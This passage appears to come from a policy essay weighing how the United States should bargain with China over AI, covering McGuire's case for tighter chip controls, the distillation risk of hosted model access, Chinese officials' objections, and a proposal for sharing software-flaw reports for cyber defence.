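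McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that concessions would only help China catch up. He believes Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. At the only official meeting on the subject, in 2024, American experts described shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks much tighter chip controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then have more reason to negotiate limits on AI because it would fear America's lead.

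McGuire's evidence is mainly about chips and shows less about hosted access, which gives a Chinese company neither chips nor weights. Hosted access could speed up a rival mainly through distillation. A licensed company could use its account for distillation while still buying more answers from resellers, and the provider would see only the company's use of its own account. Legal access would therefore add to the risk without reliably replacing the illegal trade.

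Maximum pressure could backfire. Lawfare argues that denial may have encouraged China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient set of technologies and give it away. McGuire expects pressure to produce negotiations, but it could also convince Beijing never to depend on an American supplier. Nobody can test either prediction until the gap has widened.

Beijing may not value hosted access much as a concession. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because they could allow American surveillance. Conditional access requires monitoring, so it would confirm that fear. Chinese leaders and companies mostly complain about chips, which McGuire says they regard as the biggest constraint on their AI development.

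Computing power is therefore the more plausible thing to bargain over. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the case-by-case review in BIS's November rule, which allows approvals as well as refusals. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading even chips for safety promises. They want each country to share technical advice and adopt safety measures because it considers them sensible, without waiting for a concession.

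Chinese officials reject the American reasons for restricting access. They deny the accusations of large-scale distillation and say the United States wants an AI monopoly. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Business Standard that AI "should not be owned by major countries", although China is itself moving towards closed models.

MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use American models for cyber defence, but call the idea too politically toxic even to discuss at the talks. As a narrower step, an American provider could look for flaws in software used in both countries and report them to the software's makers, including Chinese ones. Chinese hospitals and power companies could then install the fixes without access to the model.
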